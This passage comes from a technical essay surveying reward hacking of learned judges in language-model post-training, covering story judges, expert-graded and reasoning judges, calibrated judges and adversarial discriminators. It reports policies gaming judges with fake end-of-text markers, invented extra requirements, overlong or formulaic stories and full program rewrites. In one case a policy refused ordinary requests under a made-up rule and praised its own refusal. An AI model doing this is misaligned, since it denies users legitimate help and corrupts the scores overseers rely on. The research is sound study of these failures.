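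The winning story was the longer one in 65% of the pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small judge trained without this step strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%. The best judge trained on the balanced pairs reached 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tried.

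Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Losing stories tended to be dry or hard to follow, but did not typically contain grammatical errors. Users of this forum therefore upvote a particular kind of entertainment, and a judge trained on their votes learns to prefer it too.

Many general reward models seem to judge texts by spotting errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, tested judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing texts with serious grammatical or factual faults and pairs with large differences in length. Scalar reward models chose the better text only 52.7% of the time, and general language models 53.9%. Scalar reward models reach 95% on a standard benchmark where factual errors, unsafe content and ignored instructions help identify the worse response.

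Their accuracy also varied widely by genre. One scalar judge scored 61.5% on Chinese role play and 18.2% on Chinese poetry. *Beyond Correctness* interprets such swings as a sign that the judges rely on superficial rules of thumb. That is plausible, but nearly all the poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so they may rest on as few as eleven pairs.

Reasoning may help some judges of prose, but not reliably. One judge that wrote out its reasoning reached 81.8% in English, but two others of the same type reached only 57% and 63%. In *LitBench*, training judges to reason before answering lowered their accuracy from 78% to 72%.

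Judges can also score a text higher because it resembles machine writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models were much worse at picking the better of two stories when a person wrote the better one and a machine wrote the worse one than when machines wrote both. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model gave every machine-written story full marks for originality, among other qualities. Training a policy with such a judge would do little to remove the habits that professional writers edit out.

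### Training against a judge of popular stories

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a frozen *LitBench* judge for 200 steps, with 512 stories per step. They used EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test marked by a language model, as the gold score. The LitBench judge's score kept rising, while the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

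By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's private reasoning that named the Reddit forum rose from 1% to 59%, although the judge never scored the reasoning.

Their remedy keeps the judge unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent stories with their scores and looks for a bad habit that the judge seems to reward. It can add one new penalty each time. A third model checks every story against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the story's score by half a point. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled stories triggers it any longer.

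The habits on the list included:

- conversations that sound profound but contradict themselves
- ordinary plots that grow into threats to the whole cosmos
- opponents who give up their beliefs after one short speech
- several sentimental endings in a row
- a late twist in which a harmful act turns out to have saved many lives

Some of these resemble exaggerated versions of what Reddit readers liked, such as the unexpected twist. The bias towards length also returned, even though Fein and colleagues had balanced the pairs for length. They had left out every story over 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and several of the penalties were for stories of more than 2,000 words. The balanced pairs could teach the judge that length did not matter among stories under the limit, but they included no examples of stories that went on too long.

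With the penalties, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Late in training, the proxy score was 10.9 with them and 12.2 without. The method can only respond to habits that already appear in the stories, so the policy always has some time to exploit a new one.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether the list could be used to repair a judge that had learned from psychologists' preferences to score a counselling chatbot. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known bad habits, and retrained the judge. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against the retrained judge, the policy's score still rose while the quality of its counselling first improved and then declined, and most of its bad habits were new.

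## Language-model judges trained on an expert's grades

After Baldo and colleagues repaired their counselling judge, the next policy they trained exploited new faults. Developers could keep repairing a judge as the policy changes, but each repair needs new grades from someone who can tell good work from bad, and a novelist or senior researcher has time to grade only a limited amount. In two experiments from 2026, researchers trained judges on grades from a strong language model standing in for a human expert. Because a model can grade a hundred thousand stories, they could measure how much they lost by using fewer grades. But a model's grades may differ from a person's, and the second experiment shows how badly this can mislead researchers.

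### Stopping for fresh feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, asked how few expert grades a judge needs. In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each grade was a detailed written critique followed by a score from 0 to 100. The judge started from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

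Training repeated four steps:

1. The policy trains by reinforcement learning against the judge, which stays frozen for now.
2. Every so often, the expert grades about a hundred pieces of the policy's new work. Training stops if the expert's scores have clearly fallen.
3. The expert grades a fresh batch of the policy's current work.
4. The researchers use these grades to update the judge, and training resumes.

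Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which would be impractical with a human expert. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They treated these gains as the maximum training could achieve and measured the other methods by the share of the gain they recovered. Recovering 35% on stories, for example, means a rise of about 14 points.

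The table gives the results. For stories, the grade counts in the last three rows follow from the ratios that Ye and Benton report.

| Judge | Stories: gain recovered | Stories: expert grades used | Plans: gain recovered | Plans: saving in grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | only to decide when to stop | 39% | only to decide when to stop |
| Prompted with a rubric | up to 35% | about 3,000 | about 35% | 30-fold |
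| Fine-tuned on smaller batches | about 80% | about 7,500 | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuned on the largest batches | 100% | about 50,000 | 100% | less than 10-fold |
| None (trained on the expert's scores) | 100% | about 150,000 | 100% | none |

The untrained judge received the same grading instructions as the expert. Training against it improved the work at first but over-optimised within a few hundred steps. The 8% and 39% come from the last saved version before the expert's scores fell, so a developer who never consulted the expert would probably have got worse results.

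The expert model wrote each rubric from ten pieces of work that it and the judge had both graded, setting out what the judge should look for. Ye and Benton produced 20 rubrics for stories and kept the three that brought the judge's scores closest to the expert's on 800 graded stories. Most of the 3,000 grades were therefore used to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Rewrites after the first added little, and for experiment plans the rubrics did no better than the untrained judge. Putting a few of the expert's full grades in the judge's prompt mostly failed too, although examples chosen separately for each story topic also recovered about 35%.

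Fine-tuning trained the judge to reproduce the expert's critique and score. The first batch of grades had to be large, because training on a small number made the story judge agree with the expert less than it had before training. The smallest version for stories used 3,000 grades at the start and 1,500 at each update. These judges were robust enough that Ye and Benton could update them at fixed intervals, without waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

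Even the smallest of these training sets contains 7,500 critiques. If a person took fifteen minutes to write each one carefully, writing them all would take 1,875 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

### Critiques and bare scores

Ye and Benton trained another story judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many grades as they had used for the best fine-tuned judge. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round, while the judge trained on full critiques could go 800 steps between updates. New scores restored the scores-only judge's agreement with the expert each time, but it collapsed again a few hundred steps later.

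A score doesn't include the expert's reason for it. If a story gets 62, the expert may have disliked a cliché or found a hole in the plot, and the judge can fit the number using any feature that happens to go with low scores. If the expert also names the fault in a critique, the judge can learn to detect it in stories unlike those it trained on.

The judge could also learn from the expert's critiques without the scores. Ye and Benton showed it the critique of a story and had it write a grade. They discarded any grade that mentioned the critique, then trained the judge to produce the remaining grades without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain, as much as when the judge also saw the score. Human experts might find this method easier, since explaining what is wrong with a story is often easier than deciding whether it deserves 62 or 66.

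The judge trained on critiques also writes a critique before it scores each new story, while the judge trained only on scores gives a number immediately. So the first judge's robustness could come from what it learned from the critiques or from the extra reasoning before it scores.

### Why over-optimisation was hard to reverse

Ye and Benton checked the expert's scores often because they found an over-optimised policy difficult to repair. After 350 training steps against the first story judge, they collected new grades and wrote new prompts for the judge, but it generally agreed with the expert less than it had at the start. With the rewritten rubrics, it also gave nearly top marks to almost everything.

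Their training algorithm makes both problems worse. The policy writes eight stories on a topic, and each story's reward is compared with the average of the eight. If the judge gives all eight 95, the policy learns nothing. Even a perfect judge doesn't help when all eight stories share a fault. If the policy has learned to drift into another language halfway through, for example, the judge marks every story down equally, and the policy isn't pushed to stop. It can recover only if it still sometimes writes a story without the fault.

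Ye and Benton avoided this difficulty by starting again from the original model with the fine-tuned story judges from successive rounds. Training against the second- and third-round judges recovered the whole gain, but training against the first-round judge did not. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories. The later two had also learned from grades of optimised stories, and they agreed with the expert better once training had changed the policy's writing.

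### Judges that reason before scoring

The second experiment, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested judges that reason before they score. It used Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy design. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of these scores.

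Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then practised by reinforcement learning. If the gold score was s and the judge's score was ŝ, the judge earned

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

An exact match received a reward of 1, and an error of three points received 0.89. A third group of judges reasoned before scoring but learned only from this reward, without access to the gold judge's reasoning.

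Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples using Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. In the table, 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. The last column covers policies trained against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did the policies' gold scores end high? |
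|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from scores only | 85.1 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from scores only | 86.0 | No |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training was a poor predictor of the policies' gold scores. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but policies trained against it earned top scores from it while their gold scores fell. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed this fall. Rubrics improved agreement but did not prevent exploitation, nor did a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

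The scores-only judges help answer the question that Ye and Benton's comparison left open. Policies exploited these judges even though they reasoned before every score, so reasoning alone was not enough. The judges also had to learn how the gold judge reasoned. The amount of reasoning mattered too. When Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on reasoning that averaged 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, the resulting policies received lower average scores from the gold judge.

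### A high gold score from a shared error

The policies trained with the successful reasoning judges improved slowly on the gold scores for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than a hundred answers from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, to find out what had changed. The policy refused ordinary requests, made up a rule that forbade them, and praised its own refusal.

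The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though it was already instructed to give very low scores to answers designed to win high ones. Liu and colleagues tried to strengthen the instructions, without success. The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on harder general questions. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% and 86.2% respectively. It inserted fake end-of-text markers and extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the user's request.

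The usual warning signs were missing. The proxy score and the gold score rose together, and a benchmark with a different judge and different questions seemed to confirm the improvement. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers.

The way the judges learned may explain this result. A judge that gives scores without reasoning probably makes many mistakes that the gold judge doesn't, and when a policy exploits one of them, the gold judge's score falls. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge probably shares more of its mistakes, and exploiting those raises both judges' scores. This risk was already present in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Training a proxy to copy the gold judge more closely can therefore hide exploitation as well as reduce it.

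The benchmark was not a fully independent check either, because OpenAI built both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. A panel of judges therefore gives less protection than its size suggests. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation φ, then k judges are worth about

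k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes the panel worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

Models can also agree with one another more than people do. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensively an analysis covered a human-rights case. Agreement among the models was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.09 among three human annotators. But each model's scores correlated weakly with the annotators' average, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.33.

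### What a human expert would change

Liu and colleagues' results make Ye and Benton's harder to interpret. Ye and Benton's best judges also learned from the written reasoning of the expert, Opus, which then measured the improvement. A policy that had found a weakness in Opus would have seemed to recover more of the gain. The maximum gain came from training directly on Opus's scores, so it may include some exploitation of Opus. Ye and Benton stopped that training early when the outputs became too alike, which guards against one obvious kind of failure. They describe the model expert as a simplification of real expert preferences, and they ran each method only once or twice on two tasks.

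*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tests how well models can replace researchers in judging experiment plans. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the confident researcher 60% of the time. Every other model was within the range expected from guessing, including Opus 4.5, the expert in Ye and Benton's second task, and Haiku 4.5, the policy in that task.

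Ye and Benton told Opus 4.5 to give 50 to a plan that a median alignment researcher might write and 100 to one by a world-class researcher. If Opus 4.5 can hardly tell which of two proposals researchers prefer, it is doubtful that they would prefer the plans it scores higher. But the two tasks differ, and judging whether an experiment is properly specified may be easier than judging which research is worth doing. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web.

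Another difficulty with human experts is that they disagree with each other. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance, before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and keeping only confident judgements raised agreement to 68%, and also keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. By contrast, Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points, which is small beside the 39-point gain. If several novelists graded the stories, the judge would have to learn from contradictory critiques, and 7,500 grades might no longer be enough.

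Neither experiment tested a policy more capable than its expert, although human experts may increasingly face such policies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer by training a policy comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash against a frozen judge based on the weaker Flash Lite. Under ordinary training, the policy quickly exploited the judge, and it exploited an even weaker judge sooner. The paper proposes adding a critic that argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. This recovered 45% of the performance gap, and the gain lasted through many training steps.

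### Accuracy before training and robustness during it

Developers would like to know before training whether a judge will hold up. Ye and Benton derived a simple estimate. Let A be the amount by which a story's proxy score exceeds the average for its topic, and let R be the expert's score. If a small training step changes each story's probability in proportion to A, then

change in average expert score ≈ η × (average of A × R)

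where η is the size of the step. Since A averages zero on each topic, the average of A × R is the covariance between the two scores. The expert's score should therefore rise whenever judge and expert tend to favour the same stories.

In practice, the estimate usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this happened because sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, can lower the expert's score much faster than ordinary training raises it.

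A made-up example shows how a good judge can conceal such a failure. Suppose that on ordinary stories the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 5, the expert's have one of 8, and the correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 20. One story in 10,000 uses a trick that adds 30 points to the judge's score and takes 50 off the expert's. If a share s of the stories use the trick, and all of those get the same pair of scores, the covariance is

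(1 − s) × 20 − s(1 − s) × 1,500

At the start this is 19.85, almost the same as without the trick. A test on 800 stories would probably include no example of the trick. Training then makes it more common because it scores well, and once it appears in more than 1.3% of stories, the covariance is negative. From then on, each training step against the same judge lowers the expert's score.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, although equally accurate models could give different results. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found a stronger relationship using school mathematics problems. Their known answers serve as the gold standard, so judges cannot share the gold standard's errors. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies against frozen judges that saw the problem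 and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters over 150 steps. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the judge initially scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Solutions accepted | Solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 76% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
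| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 84% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, judges with higher ranking accuracy tended to show a smaller increase in the share of wrong solutions they accepted (a rank correlation of −0.69). But even the best judge in the table accepted more solutions although the policy's answers had not improved. In one typical case, a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

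Wang also tested whether a judge's advantage over the policy matters more than the judge's own ability. One judge had six times as many parameters as its policy, and a second, more accurate judge had five times as many as its policy. The first judge was fooled three and a half times sooner, although it should have lasted longer if the size ratio were the deciding factor. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as their policies.

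### A judge with calibrated probabilities

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reported a judge that a policy did not appear to exploit at all. Their company, FuturixAI, built it by adding a new output layer to a language model with 27 billion parameters. The judge takes a mathematics problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and outputs only the probability that the final answer is correct, with no written reasoning.

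A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, which removes any preference for the first option. They then adjusted the averaged probability p with the formula

reward = σ(1.036 × log(p/(1 − p)) − 0.556)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This lowers an initial probability of 0.80 to about 0.71. They fitted the two constants to 1,024 labelled answers by other models and left them unchanged during training.

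The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps and produced 25,600 solutions. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% it reached when training on the correct answers. With random rewards, it reached 72.8%. Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct solutions, whereas exploitation would normally have pushed it above that share.

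The FuturixAI judge's average reward may have stayed below the truth because the judge was far larger than its policy and was good at the subject it judged. This explanation is more likely than calibration. An ordinary judge built on the same 27-billion-parameter model had about twice the calibration error, yet its average reward also stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, and its policy reached 75.5%. Wang had calibrated his judges in a similar way before training, and policies still exploited them.

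The test was also small, with one policy and one training run per reward, and it covered only mathematics. One hundred steps may be too few to reveal a problem, since the policies Liu and colleagues trained took at least 700 to learn their most effective trick. Different kinds of judges can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied another model that gives probabilities over fixed options and found that ordinary language-model judges repeated nearly all its confident errors.

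The judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were correct. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when it trained on the correct answers. The judge accepted 9% to 10% of wrong solutions throughout those 50 steps, so the policy had not learned to exploit the judge's overconfidence by then. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

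Giving the judge the correct answer makes its task much easier. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), several model judges compared short factual answers with a reference. People checked 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after, and found no judge had accepted a wrong one. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% at each stage. Stories have no reference answer, so this safeguard can't be used to judge them.

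## Judges retrained alongside the generator on human demonstrations

Stories have no reference answer, but people have written many of them, so developers can keep retraining a judge to tell a fixed set of human stories from the generator's newest ones. This needs no new grades, unlike the periodic refreshing that Ye and Benton tested. The approach comes from adversarial imitation in robot control. Machado and colleagues did something similar in 2007, retraining a classifier of paintings after each search. Since 2025, several groups have applied the approach to language models.

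### How retraining penalises an exploit

A judge that keeps learning penalises a habit once the generator uses it more often than people do, as in the earlier example of stories that break off mid-conversation. The penalty grows as the habit spreads, without anyone having to notice or describe it.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared a frozen discriminator with one that kept learning. They were training small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, so the demonstrations came from a model rather than people. They trained the frozen discriminator against a student model that had already learned by ordinary imitation, then stopped updating the discriminator. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning against it, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled its teacher's. With the discriminator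 that kept learning, training ran for thousands of steps with no sign of this.

Human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% in almost all comparisons with the original and imitation-trained models. But Ye, Dong and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to test partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so length may still have needed monitoring.

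*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to play chords under a live melody without knowing which notes would come next. Its main reward came from judges that had learned from pop and folk songs how well chords fit a melody. The program exploited these judges by repeating a few safe chords, and a KL penalty did not prevent this. The researchers then added a reward from a discriminator that compared the program's chord sequences with those in the songs. In simulations, the chords became much more varied and still fitted the melody.

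Twelve experienced musicians played with three versions of the program. They rated the new one significantly higher than an earlier system for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". That system had also trained on fewer songs and without a separate bonus for variety, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect. The simulations do isolate it, because they included a version that was identical to the new one except that it had no discriminator.

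### Forgotten exploits and overpowering judges

When a judge keeps learning, the scores the generator is trained to raise keep changing. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a discriminator learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, its ideal score is still the log density ratio between the demonstrations and the contrast set, plus a constant for each prompt. If the contrast set contains only the generator's latest answers, every update to the generator changes this ideal score.

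Ma and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrations contain answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the generator currently does the reverse. The score for A is then log 16, or 2.77, higher than the score for B. If half the contrast set instead came from recent versions of the generator that gave the two answers equally often, the gap would fall to 2.01. The reward would still favour A but depend less on the latest batch.

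Old answers also stop the discriminator from forgetting. If a generator switches from inventing facts to refusing to answer, and the contrast set then contains only refusals, the discriminator is no longer trained to recognise inventions and the generator may be able to return to them. Ma and colleagues therefore filled half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. This raised their models' average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. Over a run of 748 updates, the discriminator did worse than chance on new answers once with the pool, compared with six times without it.

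Even without the pool, the discriminator in that run picked out the demonstration in 89% of pairs on average. The generator was therefore far from the theoretical end point, where the discriminator can only guess.

The opposite danger, also seen with robot classifiers, is that the discriminator improves so fast that it scores all the generator's work close to zero. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues updated their discriminator only when the recent average of −log(1 − D) was above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The discriminator stayed frozen until it again tended to mistake the generator's chords for human ones.

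### Learning to reason without an answer checker

RARO, or Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization, uses a retrained judge to teach reasoning from expert answers alone. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained one language model to play two roles, a policy that answers questions and a critic that tries to recognise the expert. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer.
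2. The critic receives this answer and the expert's, reasons about them in writing, and either picks one or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both roles at once.

On mathematical tasks, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. If the critic identifies the expert with probability p, picking an answer gives it an average reward of p, so declaring a tie is better whenever p is below 0.55. Once the policy writes as well as the expert, p is 0.5 and the critic should always declare a tie. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. In practice, the critic ended up declaring a tie in about 70% of its verdicts.

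Half of the critic's training examples came from a store of all the policy's past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed this store, the policy learned to cycle through a set of tricks, reusing each one after the critic had forgotten it. After about 300 steps the critic's reward fluctuated sharply, and eventually the critic output a tie every time.

The table shows the main results, with model sizes in billions of parameters. The last column gives results for reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers, which RARO did not use. For poetry, the figure is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

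| Task and demonstrations | Model size | Before training | Imitation | RARO | With answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: make 24 from four numbers (about 131,000 puzzles solved by GPT-5) | 1.5 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath: general mathematics (final answers to about 103,000 problems) | 7 | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry (about 40,000 published poems) | 7 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

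In the first two tasks, the expert's answer is short and correct, so the critic can recognise it most reliably by working out which answer is right. The game taught the critic to do this. In a sample that Cai and colleagues print, it does the arithmetic for both answers to a Countdown puzzle before choosing. When the researchers stopped the critic from reasoning in writing, it declared a tie every time, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with plain imitation (35.7%).

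Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to run knockout tournaments among several of the policy's answers. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.5% to 68.4%, but the win rate for poems, which have no right answer for the critic to work out, stayed at 25.0%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate for poems rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, so the critic's choices sometimes helped with poems too.

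Training on poems was also less stable. The rewards of both roles oscillated, and so did the quality of the poems, although it tended to rise. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles may be equally good. The reward for a tie may also have contributed. It was 0.50 for the poetry critic, no more than guessing would yield on average, so training did not favour ties when the critic could only guess.

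Without the checker, each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needed more steps because its critic first had to learn to judge answers.

### Correctness multiplied by human likeness

Where an answer checker does exist, a discriminator can reward qualities that the checker ignores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, call their version VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for an output y is

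reward = c(y) × D(φ(y))

Here c(y) is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. The feature map φ extracts the part of the output that the discriminator judges. For a bug fix, φ removes the model's reasoning and leaves the repaired program.

The average reward is the share of outputs that pass, multiplied by the average of D among them. With an ideal discriminator, the second factor depends on how closely the passing outputs resemble human ones:

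average D = 1/2 − 1/4 × Σ (p_human(z) − p_gen(z))² / (p_human(z) + p_gen(z))

The sum, known as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, runs over the possible values z of the features. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap, so the average of D is one half in the first case and zero in the second.

Damani and colleagues considered other ways of turning D into a reward. One was the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), which are negative whenever D is below one half. A correct bug fix with D = 0.2 would then receive −1.39, less than the 0 for an incorrect one. D itself is never negative, and its upper limit of 1 prevents a few extreme scores from dominating training.

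The discriminator learns only from machine outputs that pass the check. Otherwise it could recognise machine work by its mistakes, which the checker already penalises. Three further steps keep training stable:

- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- Half of its machine examples are recent, and the other half are a random sample of everything that has passed since training began.
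- Its updates pause while it classifies at least 80% of the newest batch correctly.

### Small repairs to faulty programs

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each paired with a human repair, and held back another 500 for evaluation. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to make each program pass its tests. People usually change only a few lines of a faulty program, so the researchers measured style by edit size, the number of tokens added or removed.

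VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. A model trained with reinforcement learning on the tests alone reached a similar accuracy but learned to rewrite programs from scratch. Its instructions explicitly prohibited this, but the tests did not penalise it. A programmer then has to review a whole new program instead of a small change.

One program contained two mistakes. It stored the output of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for exponentiation. A model trained by imitation corrected the symbol but missed the sorting mistake. The model trained only on tests replaced the program with a shorter one that gave wrong answers. VARL corrected both mistakes and changed almost nothing else.

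Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's score without the tests. The model learned to make small edits like those in the human demonstrations, but it did not become more accurate. They explain that the demonstrations show the size of an edit directly but show correctness only implicitly. A judge trained on them can therefore learn to recognise edits that look human without learning whether those edits work.

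RARO's critic did learn to recognise correct answers from demonstrations alone. It had two advantages over VARL's discriminator, which reads a single output and immediately gives a probability. The critic reasoned in writing and always had the expert's answer beside the policy's. The tasks also differ, because checking that four numbers make 24 is much easier than finding every mistake in a program.

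### Stories under an outside judge

The second experiment used 25,000 highly rated stories from a Reddit forum, each written in response to a prompt. Because no program can check a story, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaced the checker. A story passed if this model preferred it to the human story for the same prompt. The reward combined this frozen judge of quality with a retrained judge of human likeness.

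A different model, GPT-5.5, compared the final stories with human ones on 200 test prompts. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. Training on the outside judge alone did slightly better, but both results are far below the 50% that would mean the stories matched the human ones. Imitation training lowered the win rate because the stories became incoherent and repetitive.

To measure drift, GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories from each source on 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. For each feature, Damani and colleagues computed two quantities from the shares p_i of its possible values:

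entropy = −Σ p_i · log p_i

distance from human stories = 1/2 × Σ |p_i − h_i|

where h_i is the share among human stories. Entropy is high when stories are spread over many values and zero when they all have the same one. The distance, called total variation, is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they don't overlap. The researchers averaged both over the 15 features.

Training on the outside judge alone gave the lowest entropy and the greatest distance from human stories. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, so the distance on tone alone was at least 0.4. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. The outside judge's instructions may have contributed, because they listed tension and imagery among the qualities to look for.

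The discriminator discourages this kind of drift. If 10% of human stories and 50% of the generator's stories were ominous, an ideal discriminator that considered only tone would give an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Even if the generator's ominous stories passed the outside judge twice as often as its other stories, it would earn more reward by writing the others. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human distribution, and they won nearly as often.

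Small differences between methods on these measures mean little, because two separate samples of 200 human stories would show a distance of about 0.12 on tone if all ten tones were equally common. The averages also treat each feature separately, so a generator could match the human share of comedies and the human share of sad endings while giving every comedy a sad ending.

### A discriminator that learned to measure length

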